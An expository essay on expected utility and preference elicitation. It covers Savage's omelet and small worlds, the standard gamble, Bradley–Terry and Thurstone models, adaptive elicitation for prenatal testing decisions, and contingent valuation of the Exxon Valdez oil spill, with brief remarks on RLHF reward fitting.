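# Preference elicitation and expected utility for outcomes that people and AI systems cannot fully model

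## What expected utility requires and what can be missing

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. To apply it, a person lists the possible results of each action and gives each result a probability and a number for how good it would be. They then multiply each result's probability by its number, add up the products for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. The numbers for how good the results would be usually come from preference elicitation, which means asking people questions or observing their choices to learn their preferences. These steps are easy for a roulette bet but much harder for a lifetime with an illness one has never had, or for the behaviour of a new AI system, where people may be unable to list the results, forecast them or say how much they would mind them.

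The statistician Leonard Savage explained the parts of a decision using the example of a cook making an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). Five good eggs are already in the bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, is beside the bowl, and the cook has to use it or waste it.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
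| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and the cells are outcomes (Savage's word is "consequences"). Suppose the cook values a six-egg omelet at 1, no omelet at 0, and the saucer outcomes at 0.95 if the egg is good and 0.75 if it is rotten. If the egg has a 10% chance of being rotten, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.90 and the saucer 0.93, so the cook should use the saucer. At a 2% chance, the bowl has 0.98 and the saucer about 0.95, so the cook should break the egg straight into the bowl. The better choice changes at a little over 6%. A modest error in the probability, or in how much the cook minds washing up, can change what the cook should do.

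Once the cook has settled on a probability, each act amounts to a lottery: a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. For a lottery with outcomes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the expected utility is

$$EU = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \ldots + p_n u(x_n)$$

where $u$ is the utility function, the assignment of numbers to outcomes.

Utilities differ from sums of money even when only money is at stake. Savage retells an eighteenth-century example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in which a pauper has a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but the pauper would hardly be foolish to sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra ducat usually matters less to people the more they already have.

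### The axioms and what they deliver

Bernoulli simply assumed that people have such numbers in them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a better route in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries and proved that, if those preferences meet a few conditions, the numbers must exist. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, there are four conditions:

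- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the person likes at least one as much as the other.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. A person who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

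If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then by the theorem there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is derived from the preferences and summarises them. Philosophers disagree about whether utility also measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On either view, somebody who has no preference yet can't use the theorem to work one out.

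Completeness is the condition that is most visibly hard to meet when outcomes are unfamiliar. A person has incomplete preferences when they neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. Savage described a test that helps distinguish incomparable options from equal ones, which is to add a tiny bonus to one option. If the person regards the options as equally good, the bonus decides the choice. Someone torn between a career in medicine and a career in music will typically stay torn after an extra hundred pounds a year is added to one side, so they did not regard the careers as equally good. Savage felt some temptation to allow for incomparable options, but conjectured that it would prove "a blind alley". In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the economist Robert Aumann (1962) nevertheless developed a utility theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's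 that does not assume completeness.

### The standard gamble

Continuity also yields a way to measure. Take a patient with a damaged knee and three outcomes: walking freely (the best), a permanent limp (the present state) and a wheelchair (the worst). Set the utility of the best at 1 and of the worst at 0. Now offer an operation that leads to free walking with probability $p$ and to the wheelchair otherwise, and vary $p$. At 99% the patient accepts, and at 50% refuses. Somewhere in between lies a point of indifference. If it lies at 85%, then the limp for sure and the operation have the same expected utility, and

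$$u(\text{limp}) = 0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0 = 0.85$$

This question, called the standard gamble, measures an outcome's utility by the risk a person would accept to exchange that outcome for a better one. A patient who would take the operation only if its chance of success were at least 95% minds the limp less, and the limp has a utility of 0.95 for that patient.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If the clinician had put the wheelchair at 20 and free walking at 100, the same indifference would give the limp a utility of $0.85 \times 100 + 0.15 \times 20 = 88$. In general, one can multiply all utilities by a positive constant $a$ and add any constant $b$ without changing the order of the lotteries. Since the probabilities add up to one, every expected utility changes from $EU$ to $a \cdot EU + b$. Temperature scales work the same way. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is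 twice a rise from 10°C to 15°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

So it makes no sense to ask how many times better the limp is than the wheelchair, because the answer depends on the scale. The ratio is 88 to 20 on the second scale, and on the first it would mean dividing by zero. But ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The difference between wheelchair and limp, divided by the difference between limp and free walking, is 0.85/0.15 on the first scale and 68/12 on the second, which are equal. This ratio is meaningful because it is the odds at which the patient was indifferent. One patient's answers also don't fix a unit for comparing that patient's utilities with anybody else's.

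### Savage's subjective probabilities and his small worlds

A clinic may know from its records how often an operation succeeds, but most decisions have no such records. Savage therefore extended the theory to acts whose results depend on states of the world with no agreed probabilities. He derived both a utility function and a probability function from a person's preferences between acts, with the probability function representing that person's degrees of belief. His best-known postulate formalises the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican candidate will win the election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, then by this principle he should buy it without waiting for the result.

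Savage acknowledged that his theory, taken to its logical end, would have a person survey every possible policy for the rest of life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. Instead, they work within a "small world", a decision simplified enough that they can consider the possibilities before acting. He had no general rule for how to simplify a decision and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

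Each state of a small world lumps together many states of the larger world, and each outcome hides further uncertainty. In Savage's example, a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Although all three results look certain, the convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, whether his family stays healthy and whether prices rise. Savage concluded that "a consequence is an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

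He also found that, because of this lumping, a small world may satisfy every postulate and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer as likely as not, and a convertible is worth 3 units to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, so 2 on average. A friend offers him a convertible if the summer turns out hot. To Jones that offer is worth half of 3, or 1.5, the same as a raffle ticket with a 75% chance of a convertible. An observer who has recorded the prize only as "a convertible" will infer that Jones puts the chance of a hot summer at 75%, when he puts it at 50%. The error comes entirely from the coarse description of the prize. Savage thought people unlikely to be misled by such cases, but he could not find a practical test for them and called that "ground for caution".

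Scholars still disagree about how far the restriction to small worlds should reach. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) argues that later economists dropped it without an argument. On his reading, Savage's axioms describe the result of a long private exercise in which a person makes snap judgements, checks them against each other under every piece of news that might arrive, and revises them until they are consistent. A person can complete this exercise only in a small world. Binmore adds that it ensures only consistency, and a perfectly consistent set of beliefs may be wildly inaccurate. (He applies Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" to any use of the theory outside small worlds, which is somewhat stronger than what Savage wrote.) In *Savage Revisited*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) went further. He argues that people construct the small world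 as well as the probabilities and preferences inside it, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, good or bad, between a real problem and a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance. That seems the right way to treat the theory for the decisions at issue here, because the axioms may be perfectly sensible even when a decision bears little resemblance to a game of chance.

### When the same question gets different answers

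Unlike the patient with the bad knee, who gave one clear answer, real people may choose A over B on Monday and B over A on Friday. Random utility models allow for this by adding noise, so that a person chooses the option with higher utility only with some probability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the person as picking whichever option comes out higher after a random disturbance has shifted each utility.

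Two versions recur throughout the literature. In the Bradley–Terry model, which carries the names of two statisticians, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. The Thurstone model, from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, treats each option's utility as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the draws are independent,

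$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Let A's mean exceed B's by 0.5, and let each option have a variance of 0.5. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is 1, so the probability is $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%. A person of this kind picks the option that is better on average roughly seven times in ten. (A gap of 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry formula gives about 62%, because the noise built into that formula has a wider spread.)

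The same 69% would result from a gap of 5 and variances of 50. Choice frequencies show only how large a difference is relative to the noise, so a researcher has to assume anything beyond that. Choices between certain outcomes also don't show what risks a person would take, which the standard gamble measured. Using the fitted numbers to calculate expected utility therefore requires assuming that their scale agrees with the standard gamble's.

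Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that AI developers rely widely on models of this family. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains an AI system on a reward function, a numerical objective that developers have fitted to people's comparisons of its behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human error is partly systematic. People respond to the wording of a question and misjudge high and low probabilities in consistent directions, so more data will not average these errors out. The patient's 85% may partly reflect a poor sense of what a 15% risk is. Incomplete preferences cause an error that is harder to notice. Someone who cannot rank two options but has to pick one may pick at random, and the model then assigns the options equal utilities, although the bonus test would have shown that they were not equal.

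### Five things that can be missing

Noise and bias affect answers that a person can give. But when people cannot fully model an outcome, something that the question presupposes may be missing. Five things can be missing in this way, and a single decision can lack several of them.

Sometimes nobody has a full description of the outcome. Savage describes a shopper who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. The description "owning a racket" covers both a good game and an afternoon sitting on a beach with the racket while everyone else swims. The shopper knows how good each afternoon would be, but the description has no definite value. An interviewer who asks about it will get an answer about whichever afternoon the shopper happens to picture.

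Someone may be able to describe every possible outcome of a choice and still lack a reliable forecast of which will occur. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of choosing between moving onto a boat and staying in one's home town. Life on the boat will be free of storm damage if the boat is seaworthy, but not otherwise, while staying means life as usual either way. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.6. Moving is then better whenever the chance that the boat is seaworthy exceeds 60%, so a buyer who can only put that chance somewhere between 40% and 80% can't tell which option is better. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* explains that economists use "risk" for choices with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest. Savage's theory would still have the buyer settle on a single probability, but it doesn't guarantee that this probability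 is reliable.

A nurse considering permanent night shifts may have both the description and the forecast. She knows the hours and the pay, and colleagues have told her how often people give them up. But she has never slept by day for months and does not know what that is like. If a researcher gives her a standard gamble, she will probably name a percentage, since people generally answer researchers' questions. The researcher can't easily tell from the percentage whether she already had that preference or formed it while answering (a constructed preference).

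People may also fail to think of an outcome at all. A family planning a garden party might hire a marquee in case of rain but never think of the wasps' nest under the lawn. The family's decision table then has no column for wasps, which is different from giving wasps a low probability. Savage considered a related kind of ignorance. A cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, so Savage split the states according to the two possible answers. This works only for questions the cook has thought to ask. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect different fields' names for this problem, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unknowledge" and "bolts from the blue". Economists usually call it unawareness and have built formal theories of it.

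The last gap comes after the event, when the person judging an outcome cannot see it properly. Suppose a homeowner rates a roofer's work from the street. She has lived under a leaking roof and knows exactly how much she dislikes it, so neither experience nor imagination is the problem. But she cannot see whether the battens under the tiles are rotten, and neat tiles over rotten battens may look better than a sound repair in mismatched slate. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* lists a corresponding limit on training AI systems from human ratings, which becomes infeasible once the tasks are too complex for people to judge. A utility function fitted to the homeowner's ratings will capture how much she values a roof that looks sound from the street, although what she wanted was a dry house.

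## Prenatal testing: choosing which questions to ask when few can be asked

The standard gamble gave the patient with the damaged knee a utility for a single outcome. Medical decisions often have dozens of outcomes, and each would need its own series of questions. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) examines one such decision, whether a pregnant woman should have a test for Down's syndrome and, if so, which one. Doctors could then offer chorionic villus sampling (CVS) or amniocentesis. CVS gives an earlier and more accurate result but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. After the result, the woman must also decide whether to end the pregnancy, and either a miscarriage or a termination may reduce her chance of having a child later. Doctors could describe these outcomes and estimate how often they occur, but they did not have the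 hours needed to ask each woman how much she minded each one.

### Why the doctor cannot answer for her

Clinicians often avoided the questions by using one set of utilities for everybody, and so recommended testing to all women over 35. Harris and Washington found that this kind of rule depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst counts. Testing has the higher expected value from age 30 if the model includes only miscarriage and chromosomal abnormalities, but at any age if it includes a comprehensive range of outcomes. They also found that a woman's best course of action depended much more on her preferences than on the probability of any outcome.

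Perhaps a doctor could guess those preferences. Heckerling, Verp and Albert (1999), in *Patient or Physician Preferences for Decision Analysis*, collected ratings of written scenarios about the outcomes of testing, from patients and from their physicians. They then ran a decision model on each set of ratings to see whether it recommended CVS or amniocentesis. The two sets of recommendations agreed little more often than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.085. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If each model recommended each test half the time, a kappa of 0.085 would mean agreement for about 54% of patients, and coin tosses would manage 50%.)

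The women's choices followed their own ratings. The odds that a woman chose a given test were 4.4 times as high when the model based on her ratings recommended it. The ratio for the physicians' ratings was 1.6, and its confidence interval included 1, meaning no association. However, Heckerling and colleagues collected the ratings after the women had been referred for testing, and a woman who already leaned towards amniocentesis may have rated the scenarios to match. The study is therefore better evidence that physicians guess patients' ratings badly than that the patients' ratings caused their choices.

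### From 108 outcomes to 27 numbers

Chajewska and colleagues described each outcome by five attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Test | none, CVS, amniocentesis |
| Fetus | unaffected, Down's syndrome |
| Pregnancy loss | none, miscarriage, termination |
| Knowledge of the fetus's condition | none, accurate, inaccurate |
| Future successful pregnancy | yes, no |

There are 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. Some are impossible, extremely unlikely or absent from medical practice, but more than 70 remain. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, a companion paper first presented in 2000, Chajewska and Koller (2013) report that interviewers in this field got through about 10 outcomes an hour, so 70 would take about seven hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

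Multiattribute utility theory offers a way to ask less. It assumes that the utility of an outcome is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few attributes. Chajewska and colleagues give this example:

$$u = u_1(\text{test}) + u_2(\text{loss}, \text{future pregnancy}) + u_3(\text{knowledge}, \text{loss}, \text{fetus})$$

The first function needs 3 numbers, the second 3 × 2 = 6 and the third 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, which makes 27. (Some of these are redundant, because one can add a constant to one function and subtract it from another without changing any total. By the counting rule in the companion paper, 23 are independent.)

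Writing utility as this sum makes substantive assumptions about what the woman cares about. Pregnancy loss and future pregnancy share a function, so a miscarriage can be worse for a woman who will not conceive again. That seems right, and *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice*, a study of 72 women in San Francisco, reports in its subtitle that "long-term outcomes matter most". But the type of test has its own function, which implies that a miscarriage lowers a woman's utility by the same amount whether or not she had a test. The formula therefore does not fit a woman who would blame herself for a miscarriage caused by a test she chose.

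An analyst can't easily ask a woman which formula describes her preferences. People can often say which events depend on which, but an attribute has no utility on its own. For example, a woman can't say how good accurate knowledge is without specifying what she would learn and what else has happened. Chajewska and Koller tried to find the structure statistically, using interviews with women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 had completed an interview about 22 outcomes. The best-fitting model divided them into three groups, and models that gave the groups different structures did better than those that gave all groups the same one.

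This is suggestive, but 51 is a small number. When Chajewska and Koller generated artificial data from a single group with a partly additive structure, they needed 100 to 750 samples to recover that structure. With two groups they needed 1,000 to 5,000, and the result was still sometimes off by one variable. They acknowledge that their database is too small to show the true structure of the women's preferences.

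### Choosing the next question

Even 27 numbers are a lot to ask for, and most of them may not affect the decision. If a woman's risk of some outcome is tiny, her utility for it hardly matters. Chajewska and colleagues therefore asked only for information that would change the recommendation, rather than for the whole utility function.

They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions that a new patient might have, which they estimate from earlier patients. The next step is to find the best strategy given that distribution. A strategy is a complete plan, such as having amniocentesis and ending the pregnancy if the result shows Down's syndrome. If strategy $s$ leads to outcome $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s)$, its expected utility is

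$$EU(s) = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, E[u(o)]$$

where $E[u(o)]$ is the mean of the woman's possible utilities for $o$. Only the means appear in the formula, so one can calculate the best strategy as though they were her actual utilities.

The algorithm then asks a standard-gamble question: whether she prefers one outcome $o$ for certain or a gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome. If she prefers $o$, her utility for it is above $p$. The algorithm discards every utility function that contradicts her answer, recalculates the means and finds the best strategy again. Its next question is often about a different outcome, whereas an ordinary standard gamble would keep adjusting $p$ for the same outcome until she was indifferent.

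The algorithm chooses both $o$ and $p$ by value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision:

$$VOI = P(\text{yes})\,EU(\text{best after yes}) + P(\text{no})\,EU(\text{best after no}) - EU(\text{best now})$$

Suppose that two strategies are left. Strategy S is worth 0.70. Strategy T leads to a single outcome, and the woman's utility for it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, with every value equally likely. T is worth 0.65 on average, so S is the better choice for now. Ask her whether T's outcome is worth more than 0.70. There is a 40% chance that she says yes, in which case T is worth 0.80 on average and she should choose it. There is a 60% chance that she says no, and then she should stay with S. The expected utility after the question is

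$$0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.74$$

The question is worth 0.04. With a threshold of 0.60 or 0.80 instead of 0.70, the expected utility would be 0.73, and with a threshold of 0.50 it would stay at 0.70, since neither answer would make T strictly better than S. The best threshold here is the value at which the two strategies tie. Chajewska and colleagues prove that when the utilities are independent, the best question about any outcome uses a value at which two strategies have the same expected utility. They also prove that the number of strategies worth considering for an outcome is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree. So a computer has only a short list of thresholds to check, even though $p$ could be any number between 0 and 1.

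The interview stops when the expected loss from following the current recommendation falls below a limit set in advance. Before the question, S is the wrong choice for 40% of the possible utilities, and in those cases it falls short of the best choice by an average of 0.10, so the expected loss is 0.04. After either answer, the expected loss is zero, even though T's exact utility is still unknown. In the full problem, the algorithm estimates this loss by drawing many utility functions from the current distribution, finding the best strategy for each, and averaging how far the recommended strategy falls short of the best one.

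The value of information is usually calculated for only the next question, because calculating it for longer sequences is computationally intractable. This can make a useful question seem worthless. Suppose T instead leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the utility of each lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. No single answer can raise T's expected utility above 0.65, so neither question has any value by this measure. But if the woman answers both questions and rates each outcome above 0.70, T's expected utility is 0.75, which is higher than that of S. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as one sequential decision, which weighs the effort of answering against the improvement in the final choice.

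### Two to nine questions

Chajewska and colleagues tested the algorithm on the utility functions of the same 51 women. They split the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four of them, tested the algorithm on the fifth, and repeated this for every possible age of the mother. The results below are for two limits on expected loss, with ranges across the mothers' ages.

| | Looser limit | Stricter limit |
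|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for a model with 108 outcomes, and far fewer than an earlier method for the same decision needed (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998, *Utility elicitation as a classification problem*). They were also fairly easy at first, because people answer most reliably when the probability in the question is far from their point of indifference. On average, that distance was 0.41 for the first question and 0.13 by the third.

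Although the average losses were smaller, at least one woman would have received advice with a loss of 0.28 under the looser limit. On the 0-to-1 scale, a loss that large is as bad as replacing a 28-percentage-point chance of the best outcome with the same chance of the worst. The algorithm usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few.

The experiment took its answers from stored utility functions rather than from women answering in person, so it didn't test the effects of fatigue or misread gambles. The original interviews had covered only 22 outcomes, so many of the "true" utilities must have been estimates. The database was also too small to learn how a woman's utilities for similar outcomes are related, and Chajewska and colleagues treated them as independent. With more data, an answer about one outcome involving a child with Down's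 syndrome could inform the others, and the interviews might become even shorter.

### Doing without a prior

For many decisions there is no database of earlier patients. Wang and Boutilier proposed choosing standard-gamble questions by minimax regret, which needs only a range for each utility. Regret is the utility a person loses by choosing one strategy when another would have been better. In the example with a single uncertain outcome, the maximum regret is 0.2 for choosing S, which occurs if T is worth 0.9, and 0.3 for choosing T, which occurs if T is worth only 0.4. S therefore has the smaller maximum regret, and the interviewer then asks questions likely to reduce it.

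Both methods recommend S here, but they can disagree. Suppose records show that three quarters of women value T's outcome between 0.8 and 0.9, with the rest spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. T is now worth 0.79 on average and has the higher expected utility. The minimax choice is still S, because it ignores these records and depends only on the range, which hasn't changed. Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, notes that minimax regret often overestimates the actual regret, sometimes by a factor of ten, which can make interviews needlessly long.

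A bad prior can be worse than no prior. Suppose all earlier patients valued T's outcome between 0.30 and 0.65. Under a prior based on those values, S looks certain to be best and the expected loss is zero, so the interview ends before the first question. A woman who values T's outcome at 0.90 then loses 0.20, and the error goes undetected. With minimax regret over the full range from 0 to 1, S would have a maximum regret of 0.3, which would be a reason to ask.

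This is a realistic worry about the San Francisco data, because the women all came from counselling sessions at one centre and 19 of the 70 are missing from the analysis. Chajewska and Koller also cite evidence that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who can only imagine it. Practitioners had told Chajewska and colleagues that women who personally know a child with Down's syndrome are more likely to rate that outcome lower. A prior built from women with one mix of experiences may therefore mislead about a woman whose experiences differ. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking a few redundant questions and looking again at anyone whose answers are unusual for the population. I think this safeguard is essential to the method, even though it uses up some of the time saved.

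### Answers that depend on the questioning

All of this assumes that the woman's answers accurately reflect her preferences. Interviewers can look for her point of indifference by halving the remaining range of probabilities each time, alternating between high and low probabilities, or lowering the probability a little at a time. Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that the procedure affects the final utilities. Earlier answers can also affect later ones, as Pinto-Prades and colleagues found in a 2019 study described on the blog Healthcare Economist. The study used time trade-off questions, which ask how many years in perfect health would be as good as, say, ten years with cancer. Adaptive interviews make the influence of earlier answers harder to correct, because women who answer differently are then asked different questions.

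People also distort probabilities. If someone treats an 85% chance of success as though it were 75%, a standard gamble will give the limp a utility of 0.85 when 0.75 would be right. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed the tradeoff method to avoid this. They asked people to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. Under disease 1, the new operation gives $r$ years of life and the common operation gives $R$, which is more. Under disease 2, the common operation gives $x_0 = 6$ years, and the subject states how many years $x_1$ the new one would have to give for the two to be equally good. If the subject gives disease 1 a weight of $v$ and disease 2 a weight of $w$, indifference means that

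$$w\,[u(x_1) - u(x_0)] = v\,[u(R) - u(r)]$$

The subject then answers again with $x_1$ in place of $x_0$, and states a new value $x_2$:

$$w\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)] = v\,[u(R) - u(r)]$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so the steps from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and from $x_1$ to $x_2$ are worth the same amount. Because the weights cancel out, they may be badly distorted, or unknown to the interviewer, as long as they stay the same from one question to the next.

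For the 41 people whose answers Wakker and Deneffe could use, the average lifespans were 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. On a scale where the first has utility 0 and the last has utility 1, the tradeoff method gives the three in between utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Twenty of the subjects also valued their own three middle lifespans by standard gamble, and the averages were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. Expected utility theory predicts no difference between the two sets of utilities. If the tradeoff answers are right, the standard gamble greatly exaggerated how much these people valued a short but certain life.

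The tradeoff method needs more questions, and each answer feeds into the next, so mistakes carry forward. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude 13 of their original 54 subjects, five of them for answers that violated the rule that more years of life are better. As they describe it, the method also requires an outcome that the interviewer can vary by degrees, such as years of life or money. A miscarriage can't be varied this way, so the method can't simply replace the standard gamble in prenatal testing. Hines developed another kind of gamble question that accounts for distorted probabilities and can still reduce minimax regret, and tested it on simulated users.

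Plain mistakes also reduce the value of a question. If the woman choosing between S and T answers wrongly 10% of the time, the value drops from 0.04 to about 0.027, provided the algorithm allows for errors. The algorithm of Chajewska and colleagues doesn't allow for them and rules out every utility function that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake can rule out the true one.

Developers now also use language models to conduct such interviews, but at the start of 2025 the mathematical methods were still divided much as they had been twenty years earlier. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, describe regret-based methods as fast but unable to tolerate a wrong answer. Bayesian methods can tolerate wrong answers, but they need a prior and are often too slow for live use. They propose generating many possible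 sets of preferences, counting how many of the person's answers each one contradicts, and keeping those with the fewest contradictions or nearly the fewest. If people err on 10% of questions, a wrong set of preferences that differs from the true one on ten questions will contradict, on average, eight more answers than the true set does. It will therefore usually be discarded, even though the true set also contradicts a few answers.

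In computational tests, this procedure was accurate and fast enough to use during a conversation. It applies to choices such as renting a house, where each option has known scores for rent, location and bedrooms, and the person's utility is a weighted average of those scores. A woman deciding about amniocentesis also faces risks, and her utility for a miscarriage may depend on whether she can have another child. A weighted average of separate scores cannot express that dependence.

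## The Exxon Valdez oil spill: pricing damage that people had never thought about

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* left the shipping lanes in Prince William Sound, Alaska, to avoid icebergs, ran onto a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Economists then had to value damage to a place that most Americans would never see, whereas the women in San Francisco had valued outcomes that could soon have happened to them. Economists can estimate what anglers and boaters lose from a spill by studying the trips they make. But *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, explains that people may also care about a wild coast they never visit, perhaps because they want later generations to have it or feel responsible for looking after it. Economists call the value people place on such a coast passive-use value. In 1989 a federal appeals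 court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for its loss, so Alaska needed an estimate of it for its case against Exxon.

### Asking households to vote

Passive use leaves no trips or purchases to study, so economists ask people directly. In contingent valuation, an interviewer describes a change in something that has no market price and asks what people would pay for it. The word "contingent" is there because the answers depend on the scenario that the interviewer describes. For a household with income $y$, the most it would pay to prevent a spill is the amount $w$ for which

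$$u(y - w, \text{no spill}) = u(y, \text{spill})$$

The household is then as well off with a clean coast and less money as it is with an oiled coast and all its money. This question measures outcomes in money, where the standard gamble used risk.

Alaska's survey took 18 months to develop, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) reported the results to the state's attorney general, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) later presented them in a journal. Strictly, the survey should have asked how much money would compensate people for the spill, because the public already owned the Sound. But people tend to find that question implausible, since they don't believe a public coast is theirs to sell. The survey therefore asked about willingness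 to pay, which in theory gives a figure no higher than the compensation.

Interviewers visited a random sample of American households and spoke to 1,043 people, a response rate of 75%. Each interview took about 40 minutes, nearly half of it spent on explanation. The interviewers showed maps and photographs, but no photographs of oiled birds, which might have raised people's answers. They told people that 22,600 dead birds had been found and that the true toll was between 75,000 and 150,000. They also said that no bird species was in danger of extinction and that numbers should recover within three to five years.

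They then described a programme to prevent another such spill. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound and contain the oil if there was an accident anyway. The oil companies would pay a special tax, and every household would pay a one-time tax. They asked each respondent whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a given amount, chosen at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120.

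| Cost to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Anyone who voted for the programme then heard a higher price, and everyone else heard a lower one. If someone accepted $30 but refused $60, the most they would pay was somewhere between the two. Carson and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal and used these ranges to estimate a median of about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion.

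The total depends heavily on the choice of average. About 29% of respondents would pay less than $5, and about 9% would pay more than $250. If every respondent's limit were at the bottom of their range, the mean would be $53.60, with $22 of that coming from the top 9%, and the total would be $4.87 billion. A curve fitted to the same answers gives a mean of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion. Adding up everybody's loss requires the mean, but the mean depends heavily on a few people who were not asked for their upper limit. Carson and colleagues used the median as a deliberately low estimate. Exxon eventually settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, in addition to the more than $2 billion it had spent on response and restoration.

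### About $80 for any number of birds

Exxon had meanwhile hired its own economists. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people would pay more to prevent more damage. They asked about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, rather than about the spill, which was an emotional subject. Wire-net covers over the ponds would save the birds but raise prices. Recruiters in two Georgia shopping malls gave 1,205 shoppers a questionnaire that asked for the most they would pay. The questionnaire's three versions differed only in how many deaths the covers would prevent each year.

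| Deaths prevented per year | Answers analysed | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test". If each extra bird makes the outcome better, $w$ has to rise with the number of birds. The payments hardly rose, which economists call insensitivity to scope.

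Individual answers varied so much that the means are imprecise. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about $29 either way for the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes. The true increase could therefore be as much as $37, or nearly half, which would still be very little for a hundred times as many birds. Desvousges and colleagues also had to leave out 29% of the answers, many because the shopper gave no number or objected to paying at all.

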